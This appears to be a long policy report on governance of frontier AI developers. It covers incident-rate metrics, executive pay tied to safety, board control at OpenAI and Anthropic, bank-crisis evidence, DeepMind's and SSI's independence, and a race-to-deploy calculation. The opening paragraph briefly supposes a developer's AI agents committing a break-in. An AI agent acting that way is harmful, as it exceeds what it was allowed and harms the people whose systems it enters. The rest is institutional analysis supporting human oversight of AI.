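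An incident rate can improve in a disastrous year even if it includes every death. Such rates usually count cases per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Suppose a company's staff work 40 million hours a year. In the first year they have 160 recordable injuries, a rate of 0.80. In the second they have 120 injuries and 11 deaths, a rate of about 0.66, so the company can report an 18% improvement. A developer that scored safety by counting harmful chatbot answers could have the same problem, because thousands fewer bad answers would outweigh one break-in by its agents.

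Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011) shows that executives received 44.8% of their target bonuses for 2010, under a plan that covered safety, finance, new rigs and a business planning system. Chief executive Steven Newman's target equaled his $900,000 salary, so he would have received about $400,000. SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim's Families* (2011) put the safety part at 25% of executives' bonuses, which would be about $100,000 for Newman, compared with a $5.4 million target for his long-term stock awards. With so little money tied to safety, even a perfect measure of it would have had little influence.

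In 2009, Transocean withheld all executive bonuses after four deaths "to underscore the company's commitment to safety", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the National Wildlife Federation's *Gulf Spill Rig Owner*. The SEC asked why deaths had stopped bonuses in 2008 and 2009 but not in 2010, when 11 people died. The pay committee had the discretion to cancel or pay bonuses in either case. When Transocean revised its disclosure, the SEC objected that it still left out past figures for incidents and deaths, and a comparison between the Deepwater Horizon and the company's roughly 130 other rigs.

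The pay plan had not withheld senior executives' safety bonuses, but widespread media coverage led them to give up the money. Within a week of the filing, they said they would donate it to a fund for the victims' families, according to Dittrick in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*. SkyTruth put the total at $250,000.

Injury rates can also mislead because small accidents have different causes from large ones, so a company can prevent falls and cuts without making an explosion any less likely. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, American investigators found that managers had taken low injury rates as a sign of safety while the plant's equipment and procedures deteriorated.

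Tying money to injury rates may also discourage people from reporting injuries. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared 38 construction companies' official injury records with medical claims from the same projects. Based on the claims, the companies should have recorded 10.9 injuries per 100 workers, but they recorded only 3.1. Companies with a poor safety climate left out 81% of these injuries, compared with 47% at companies with a good one. The study did not test whether bonuses caused the under-reporting.

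There is little direct evidence on how bonuses affect reporting. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies of whether safety incentive programmes affect injury reporting, and neither found a link. Several experts nevertheless told the office that rewarding low injury rates discourages reporting. The temptation not to report is probably stronger at an AI company, because an injured worker needs treatment, which is hard to hide, whereas only a few colleagues may know that a model misbehaved in an internal test.

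### Scoring conduct

The main objection to tying pay to risk outcomes is that the catastrophes that matter most are too rare to be a useful measure of an executive's performance. If a reckless launch has a 1% chance of disaster, an executive who makes ten of them has about a 90% chance of a clean record. A pay committee that looks only at outcomes would then rate that executive the same as a careful one, and perhaps pay a larger bonus for launching sooner. After a large enough catastrophe, the company might not exist to claw back the executive's pay.

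Supporters of risk-linked pay answer that a company can score conduct instead. It can record whether staff started using a model before its required tests were finished, whether a report of an incident reached the board on time, or whether someone changed a test after seeing the result. Executives control these things directly, and breaches happen often enough to measure.

This makes a large difference to the stake a company needs. Suppose the executive with $500 million in shares can avoid the $10 million delay only by skipping a review, and the company has an 80% chance of finding out. If the company can collect in half of the cases it discovers, it needs a recoverable stake of $25 million, or 5% of the executive's shares. Deterring the same executive from a one-percentage-point risk of catastrophe took a stake of $2 billion. If the money is in deferred shares, the chance of collecting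 should be better than half, and the stake could be even smaller.

Conduct scores can also encourage managers to hide breaches. Anthropic volunteered in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. Managers who lose money for such admissions will make fewer of them. American aviation rewards disclosure instead. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. An AI company could similarly deduct little or nothing from a manager's deferred pay for a breach the manager reports promptly, and cancel most of it if the manager hides one.

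The other weakness is that a conduct score covers only what the rules require. A committee can easily see that a review took place, but it is harder to tell whether the reviewers had enough time or whether anyone wanted to hear their answer. Executives who can rewrite the company's safety framework can also remove requirements on which they would score badly. Conduct scores therefore work best for rules that executives cannot change alone, including rules that give someone else a veto.

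Changing how a company pays its safety reviewers may be the cheapest reform. International banking standards have called since 2009 for the pay of risk-control staff to be independent of the business they oversee. A safety reviewer who holds $5 million of their AI company's shares loses $100,000 if their objection delays a launch and the share price falls by 2%. The company could pay such reviewers mostly in cash, or in shares they cannot sell for several years. The pay would have to compete with research jobs that come with valuable stock, but the company employs few of these reviewers, and each can affect many launches.

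## Board composition and control of the board

Directors sit on the committee that would cancel an executive's deferred pay and on the committees that oversee model safety at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also hire the chief executive and can dismiss one who ignores safety rules. Reformers therefore often ask for an independent board, but a board can be independent in one respect and not others.

### Four questions about a board

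American stock exchanges generally count directors as independent if they do not work for the company and have no material ties to it. A director can meet that test and still owe their seat to the chief executive's recommendation, answer to a founder who holds most of the votes, or know little about AI. It is more useful to ask who appoints the directors, who can remove them, what duty they owe and what they know.

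The same people often hold the power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. Appointments shape a board over years, but the power to remove decides what happens in a dispute, because directors who expect to lose their seats soon may give way.

Directors' legal duties determine which interests they may put first. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against its public purpose, so being harmed by a model does not give someone that right. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together hold at least $2 million of its stock.

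Boeing shows why a board's knowledge of safety should be assessed separately from its independence. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors, most of whom counted as independent. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. A Delaware judge let the case go ahead in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

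### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company that sold OpenAI's products. Investors owned stakes in that company but could not vote on the directors, who chose their own successors. On paper, this made the board unusually well protected from outside pressure.

On Friday, November 17, four of the board's six members (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the dismissal only just before the public did.

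Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. Employees also had a financial reason to want him back, because his dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of some of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors appointed one interim chief executive and then, two days later, another. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to accept, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, joined them.

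By late Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, D'Angelo kept his, and two new directors joined him.

Nobody legally overruled the board, but OpenAI needed its staff's work, its investors' money and Microsoft's computers, and each group could withhold what it provided. Microsoft's offer of jobs did the most to make the staff's threat to quit credible. It meant that 700 people could keep working together under Altman, at a company that already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, instead of having to look for jobs separately. The directors could have held out, but they might have ended up governing a company with hardly any employees.

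In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale finished a review of these events for the new board. According to Stokel-Walker, the firm found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the decision, not concerns about safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers but hastily, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. The people who commissioned the review owed their seats to the old board's defeat, and OpenAI published only a summary.

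Fried and Reiter still describe the dismissal as apparently due in part to safety. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is right, mistrust of Altman directly affected safety, because a board cannot judge whether a model is ready if it cannot believe its chief executive. On either account, the episode is strong evidence about a board's power to dismiss a chief executive whom the staff support.

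Fried and Reiter go further and argue that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, the directors who worried about him left, and Sutskever and Mira Murati later founded rival companies. Fried and Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let a self-perpetuating group of independent directors override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Gioino (2026) reports in *Harvard Law* that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months that followed. Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 and gave the partner the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. It later spun off the ice-cream business.

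The comparison supports a warning more than a general rule. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have given such guardians power over investors, and the third, Anthropic, has not had a comparable crisis. An unpopular bid for another company's consumer health business also hurt Unilever's share price in early 2022. Nobody can observe how safe OpenAI would have become under a different chief executive, or if the board had never acted.

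A board that wanted its dismissal of a chief executive to last could prepare better than OpenAI's did. It could agree on a successor whom staff respect, gather evidence that it is willing to publish, and speak to the main supplier of computing power before acting. Speaking to the supplier is risky because a company with billions of dollars at stake may warn the chief executive.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

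The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company, so investors cannot vote any of them out. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may also weigh profits on other matters.

This duty is unusually strong, but directors could disagree over which decisions concern safety. A launch date, for example, affects both the amount of testing and the quarter's revenue. Directors who treated it as an ordinary business decision could still consider shareholders' interests. California's attorney general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement that contains the duty, but an outsider would rarely learn the directors' reasoning.

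The same people also hold most of the seats on both boards. In May 2026 all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, according to Fried and Reiter. If the company's directors approved a reckless launch, the Foundation's directors would have to decide whether to remove a board made up mostly of themselves. Directors who attend the company's meetings do know more about its models than a separate board that meets a few times a year. But Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The Foundation's 26% stake adds to that difficulty, because the money the Foundation can give away depends on how well the company does.

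The exception in May was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Paul Christiano also joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Christiano is one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and was among the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He attends meetings of OpenAI's company board as a non-voting observer, so he can hear what its directors hear and judge them without being one of them. This arrangement reduces the overlap between the two boards while keeping Foundation directors informed about the company, but two such directors cannot outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

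Jesse Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board himself. Fried does not expect its members to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks they are as independent of investors as the 2023 board was, and that future directors may get along less well with management. He is mostly concerned for investors. For safety, the same facts suggest that the current directors have plenty of legal power but little wish to use it against Altman.

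Fried also thinks that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares to the public at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to change the 2025 terms. OpenAI's executives therefore can't easily undo the arrangement on their own, but a future attorney general who wants the company to stay and grow in the state might agree to loosen it.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

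At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes, so it will normally determine the result.

The Trust is meant to have five members. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though the company's founders helped choose the first group. The Trust had four members in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

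The fifth seat became vacant in August when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the Trust to become Anthropic's head of global affairs. There is no sign that the prospect of the job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who might want a senior post at the company has a reason not to annoy its executives. A ban on such moves for two or three years after leaving the Trust would have few drawbacks and would remove doubts about a trustee's motives.

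Mowshowitz writes that the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees know a great deal about health, economics, science and security, but none of the four made their name in AI safety. Their influence is also indirect. They have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they act mainly by advising and choosing directors. The company must notify them before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice gives the directors they elected a chance to object.

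The Trust's four seats out of seven give it a majority only when all four are filled. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a reading of the company's charter by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left the Trust with three of the six remaining directors. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so his side would have won if the directors had split according to who elected them.

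Older versions of the charter also required either 61% of the board or a director chosen by investors to agree on some matters, so the Trust's four directors out of seven, or 57%, could not decide those matters alone. The charter that loops read no longer contained that rule. But Sharma notes that the charter Anthropic proposed for its sale of shares adds approval requirements for one of the Trust's seats, so the Trust may not be able to fill all four freely.

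Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share carries no right to profits and that issuing new stock cannot dilute it. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the votes of the public's shares. It disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders remaining in it for 90 days.

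Each founder also holds about 240 million ordinary shares, which would put the seven founders' combined stake at roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the remaining fifth would still be worth about $4 billion per founder. The founders can therefore resist other shareholders, but unlike the trustees, they have a financial interest in the company.

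KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms when the founders' share ends. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the directors each year, and the Trust would still elect the majority. Until then, the founders remain involved in choosing directors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, usually requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies controlled by a single body. Anthropic uses that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating committee.

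### Who can overrule the Trust

The rules for amending the Trust have changed more than the rules for electing directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three original ways to amend the Trust. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, as a "failsafe" for investors, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow over time, so that overriding the trustees would become harder as the technology became more powerful.

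Fried and Reiter call the stockholders' route a kill switch because investors could use it to end the Trust and remove the directors it appointed. They consider this Anthropic's main advantage over OpenAI. Trustees who know investors can dismiss them will probably not push a dispute as far as OpenAI's board did in 2023, and Fried expects them to back down if investors object strongly enough.

That is reassuring for an investor, but it is also how the lever could fail. Shareholders would have most reason to get rid of the Trust when a safety decision would cost them a great deal, which is also when the Trust is most useful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, argued that lawyers could easily write an agreement that left the trustees weak in practice, even without meaning to. Outsiders could not check at the time, because Anthropic did not publish the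 agreement until October 2026, with its registration statement.

The sale of shares also changed who can override the Trust. According to Mowshowitz's detailed review of the filing, the founders and employees together can now overrule it. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties have to agree. Outside investors are in a weaker position than before, because public shares together never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote. They cannot win any decision that depends on that vote unless the founders join them or disagree among themselves.

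Moving the override from investors to insiders protects the Trust from a hostile fund or a takeover. It gives less protection in a conflict like OpenAI's in 2023, when about nine in ten employees took the chief executive's side within three days. OpenAI's staff could only pressure the board by threatening to leave, but a similar majority at Anthropic, with the founders' support, might have enough votes to override the Trust. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, and some would probably support the trustees. But they also own shares, and a trustee's objection to a profitable launch would cost them money.

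If the founders ignored the Trust and the trustees did nothing, an outside shareholder could sue to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma explains that a person or group would first need 10% of the voting power of the Non-Trust Voting Shares. They must have held it continuously for at least a year and must keep it until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold.

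The size of the required stake depends on how many shares count. If half of the company's stock counted, 10% of that half would be worth $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Only a handful of funds could hold that much, so in most cases investors would need to form a coalition and keep it together for years. Delaware's threshold for suits over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty is only $2 million, but such a suit would concern how the directors weighed different interests, not whether anyone had respected the Trust. In practice, the agreement depends on the trustees to defend it.

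### Alphabet and Meta

Neither Alphabet nor Meta has a trust or a foundation between its founders and its board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with ten votes each, which together give them just over half of the votes at Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chair, has about 60% of the votes there. Directors of both companies stand for election every year, so the founders can replace any of them at the next election. Most directors on both boards qualify as independent under stock exchange rules, even though they need the founders' votes to keep their seats.

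| | Who chooses most directors | Who can remove them | Duty on safety | Committee that oversees safety risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Foundation | Foundation | Mission only | Safety and Security Committee, at the Foundation |
| Anthropic | Trust | Trust | Balance of profit, people affected and public purpose | Board safety and risk committee |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding a majority if they agree | The same | Company and shareholders | Audit and compliance committee |
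| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Company and shareholders | Audit and risk oversight committee |

A founder with a majority of the votes can protect safety work from other shareholders if he wants to. Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year and no investor could dismiss him, but he could also release one over the objections of every other director. Alphabet differs slightly because Page and Brin have to agree and neither runs the company day to day, so its chief executive answers to someone else.

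Directors at these companies have some duty to monitor safety. The Boeing case suggests that an American board can face a lawsuit if it sets up no way to monitor a risk central to the business. But the duty is mainly to have a system for receiving information, so directors who hear a warning, discuss it and approve the launch anyway will usually have met it.

### What happened at banks with independent boards

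Researchers can compare many banks' boards before and after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and the results suggest that independent directors are not enough on their own.

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis. They attributed this to these boards raising more new capital at the time. Selling new shares when prices are very low hurts existing shareholders, but it makes a bank less likely to fail, which protects its creditors.

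If the aim is to protect people outside the company, an independent board that makes shareholders pay for a larger cushion is doing its job, though this will count as a failure in a study that measures success by the share price. Firms with more institutional investors, such as pension funds, also had worse returns, but in their case because they had taken more risk before the crisis.

*The credit crisis around the globe* (2012), a related study by Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz, found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse than others between July 2007 and December 2008. These banks had not been less risky beforehand. The study began with 98 large banks around the world and used a standard measure of how far a board's features favour shareholders. Beltratti and Stulz saw the results as a serious challenge to the idea that bad governance was a main cause of the crisis.

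A likely reason is that shareholders can benefit from a bank taking large risks. They keep the gains if a bet pays off, while creditors and taxpayers bear part of the loss if it does not. A board that serves shareholders well has no reason to stop such a bet, even if every director is independent of management. The same is true at an AI company, where shareholders can lose no more than their investment but the harm to others has no such limit. Safety therefore depends on whether directors are independent of those who profit from the risk, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to arrange such independence.

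Directors' lack of knowledge was also a problem. Outsiders filled nearly all the seats on the board of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose failure in September 2008 set off the worst of the crisis. They included a theatre producer and a retired admiral, and few of the directors had recent banking experience. The board's finance and risk committee met only twice in 2007.

The most encouraging evidence concerns the people who report to the board. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli examined just over 70 of the largest American bank holding companies, using data from 1995 to 2010. They gave each bank a score based on several features:

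- whether it had a chief risk officer, and whether that person was a senior executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee met often and had an independent member with banking experience

Banks with higher scores before the crisis later had fewer bad loans, better returns and less exposure to rare but very large losses. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was also associated with less exposure to such losses the next year.

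Banks that were already cautious may have been more likely to appoint a powerful risk officer, so their caution may explain part of the result. Using earlier scores to predict later risk makes simple reverse causation less likely, but it cannot rule out lasting differences in attitude between banks. The score also measures the risk officer's rank, pay and meetings, not what the officer stopped. Banks' risk officers could draw on decades of data about loan losses.

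Together, the bank studies support moderate confidence that a senior risk officer who reports to an informed board committee reduces dangerous risks. They give little support for simply adding independent directors. A developer that wanted to copy what seems to have worked in banking would make its head of safety one of its most senior executives and let that person meet the directors without the chief executive present. It would also need at least one director who can read a report on a model's capabilities and notice which tests are missing.

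## Separating research from revenue pressure

A director who notices a missing test still relies on the people who run the tests, whose salaries and chips usually come from the business that wants to sell the model. Separating research from the business weakens that dependence, so a bad quarter or a promised launch date has less influence on what researchers study and report.

### What a company could separate

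A developer could shield all of its frontier research, including the training of new models, from revenue pressure. Its research chief could then hold a model back for months without answering to a sales team. The developer could instead shield only safety research, or only the people who test models and judge whether the results are good enough.

| What the company separates | Decisions it protects | Decisions still open to sales pressure | Cost |
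|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier research | What to train, and when a model is ready | How to sell and deploy the finished model | Very high, because training needs so much compute |
| Safety research | Which dangers to study and which results to publish | Training and release | Moderate |
| Testing and judgement | Whether a model passes | What to train, and whether to obey the verdict | Low, mainly salaries and access to models |

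Companies and reformers often talk about "independent research" without specifying which kind of independence they mean. A laboratory may have complete scientific freedom while its parent company decides when to launch products, and a well-protected testing team has no say over how fast the company builds more dangerous models.

### Five ways to do it

A separate legal entity has its own directors, employees and contracts, but how much this protects researchers depends on what the entity owns. It can refuse its parent's requests if it holds the rights to its discoveries and a long contract for computing power. A parent that appoints the entity's directors and pays its bills month by month can impose its wishes without breaking any agreement.

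Guaranteed funding for several years lets researchers start work that may fail. The best evidence for this comes from biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and also more papers that hardly anyone cited. The institute picks its scientists carefully, so some of the difference may come from selection. Long grants also lose some of their effect near the end, when researchers start to think about renewal.

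Reporting and information barriers can separate testers from revenue pressure within a single company. Testers report to someone with no revenue target, sales staff may not contact them about a pending decision, and they don't see forecasts of what a delay would cost. Such barriers are inexpensive, but at most developers the research and sales departments both answer to the same chief executive, who can see information from both sides.

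A cap on investors' returns still lets the company sell products but removes part of the reward for a gamble. Suppose a careful plan would certainly return 12 times investors' money, while a reckless plan has a 10% chance of returning 200 times and otherwise returns nothing. The reckless plan returns 20 times their money on average, so investors who care only about the average prefer it. If the company caps returns at 100 times, that average falls to 10 and they prefer the careful plan. But if the reckless plan instead has a 50% chance of returning 30 times, its average is 15, and they prefer it even with the cap. A cap has to be low to affect ordinary commercial decisions, and a low cap deters investors.

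A laboratory can also avoid pressure from customers and launch dates by selling nothing, though it still has to satisfy whoever pays for its computers.

### DeepMind's independence from Google

*Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) reports that DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 and that Google bought it for $400 million in 2014. The founders sold the company for money and computing power, but tried to keep control of the most important decision by contract. 9to5Google, relaying an investigation by the magazine 1843, describes an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement from the time of the sale. Under it, Google could not unilaterally take control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and an ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. The companies never announced who sat on the board.

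DeepMind's managers later negotiated for more independence, proposing a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). A board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, whose job included building the models behind Google's products.

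DeepMind may have lost more of its separation from Google in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers feared the end of the long-standing firewall between the two. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Either way, Google was under clear commercial pressure, having already missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

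The 2014 contract protected DeepMind against one event, the creation of AGI. Google gained control gradually, through budgets, reporting lines and a merger, none of which required anyone to declare that AGI had arrived. A contract meant to preserve a laboratory's independence would need to cover those decisions too.

During its years of relative freedom, DeepMind produced AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These projects are some evidence that separation helps long scientific projects. They are little evidence of whether it leads a laboratory to hold back a dangerous model, because DeepMind had no model at the time that posed today's risks.

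### How OpenAI outgrew its limits on profit

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but by OpenAI's later account, donors gave only about $130 million. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power.

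OpenAI's cap on investor returns was too high to affect most decisions. It mattered only if an early investment grew a hundredfold, and until then investors gained from every extra dollar of profit. Later investors still wanted it removed. When SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, it kept the right to cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

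OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Altman said that OpenAI had taken on $1.4 trillion in financial obligations, and that its need for capital made a stock market listing its most likely path.

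A year before the change, McDonnell and Rozenshtein had warned that benefit-corporation status would be a "fig leaf" if OpenAI abandoned non-profit control. OpenAI kept that control, partly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on it. But Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen calls the control illusory because he sees no evidence that the non-profit has ever imposed its values on the business.

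OpenAI loosened its limits on investor returns twice, both times because it needed more money than investors or donors would supply under the old limits. Its leaders may also have had other reasons, and a different board might have chosen to keep the company small. Still, this history suggests that a limit on returns is unlikely to last at a company whose costs are growing much faster than the money it can raise under that limit.

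### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It promises "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and a business model that insulates safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. At its launch, Hetzner (2024) pointed out that the founders had not explained how they would cover its costs and give investors a return.

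Investors have funded SSI so far. In July 2026 it had no product or revenue, but investors valued it at $32 billion, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). The chipmaker Nvidia had just made an investment that would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within a year. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (智东西, 2026) cites press reports that Nvidia was investing $5 billion, on top of about $7 billion SSI had raised earlier. SSI's LinkedIn page listed 33 people.

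SSI has resisted some commercial pressure. i-SCOOP recounts that Meta tried and failed to buy it, though the co-founder Daniel Gross then left for Meta in the summer of 2025. SSI has also gone two years without a product, which none of the larger developers could do now. In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might be about to present its first. If SSI starts selling a model, its experiment in separating research from revenue pressure will be largely over.

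Outsiders can't tell whether insulation from revenue pressure has made the company's research safer, because it keeps its work secret. Having no customers doesn't slow the company, because its founders want to move quickly. Their plan is to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. The company has also taken investment from Nvidia, which sells chips and profits when AI companies need more of them.

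### Who pays for the computers

Separating all frontier research from revenue pressure is difficult mainly because the research is so expensive. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports figures from the company's prospectus for the first half of 2026. Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $9.7 billion, or about 60% of that amount, on computing and infrastructure for research and development. At that rate, all the money Safe Superintelligence has reportedly raised, including $5 billion from Nvidia, would cover Anthropic's research computing for just over seven months.

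Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, and it must pay for much of this whether or not customers want its models. Including chip leases, Kahn estimates the total at up to $750 billion, a little below Mowshowitz's estimate. In June 2026, the company had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, or about 2% of its cloud commitments, and many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

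Savings could make a developer's research somewhat independent of revenue for a while. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. That would pay for almost seven years of research computing at the early 2026 rate. If that spending doubled every six months, as the company's total compute spending recently did, the money would last less than 18 months.

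OpenAI depends on outsiders in a similar way. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI reportedly had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. A rule that kept sales staff away from OpenAI's researchers would not have removed this dependence.

Separating only safety research from revenue pressure looks affordable. A fund that spends 5% of its value each year would need about $388 billion to cover all of Anthropic's research computing at the early 2026 rate, but about $23 billion to cover the 6% share that Anthropic estimated for safety work in July. The smaller estimate leaves out salaries and future growth, so the real figure could easily be several times higher, but a company worth more than $1 trillion could still afford it. For comparison, the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to health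 and to protection against AI's cybersecurity risks.

The fund's investments matter as well as its size. If it held mostly the developer's own shares, a delayed launch would reduce the money for safety research, so the research would still depend on the developer's commercial success. A fund of government bonds would avoid this. Safety researchers would still need a right to use the developer's chips and newest models, since money alone cannot buy access to a model before its release.

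### Pressure without sales targets

Even a fully endowed laboratory would have rivals. Researchers want to make discoveries first and, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out, even engineers who worry about AI's risks are drawn to cutting-edge laboratories.

A laboratory that cares only about safety can also decide to rush. Suppose two laboratories are racing to build a very powerful system. Each believes that its own system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's a 20% risk, and each has an even chance of finishing first. The overall risk, as each sees it, is 15%. One of them considers a delay for more testing, which would cut its own risk to 8% but also cut its chance of finishing first to 30%:

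| Choice | Calculation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither delays | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% | 15% |
| Only this laboratory delays | 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 20% | 16.4% |
| Both delay, and the rival's risk falls to 16% | 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 16% | 12% |

Neither laboratory delays, because delaying alone seems to make the world more dangerous, although both would be better off if they delayed together. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on each laboratory trusting itself more than its rival. People who start AI companies because they worry about other people's AI probably think this way. Removing the profit motive would not change this reasoning.

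ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Amodei proposed common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments. He also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI postponed its IPO that year while it continued its safety work, and the delay also spared it some pressure from new shareholders.

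Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept the evaluators but, as in its safety framework, wants the rest to apply across the industry. This position is consistent with the calculation above, but also convenient for a company that owes so much for computers.

### Antitrust limits on a joint slowdown

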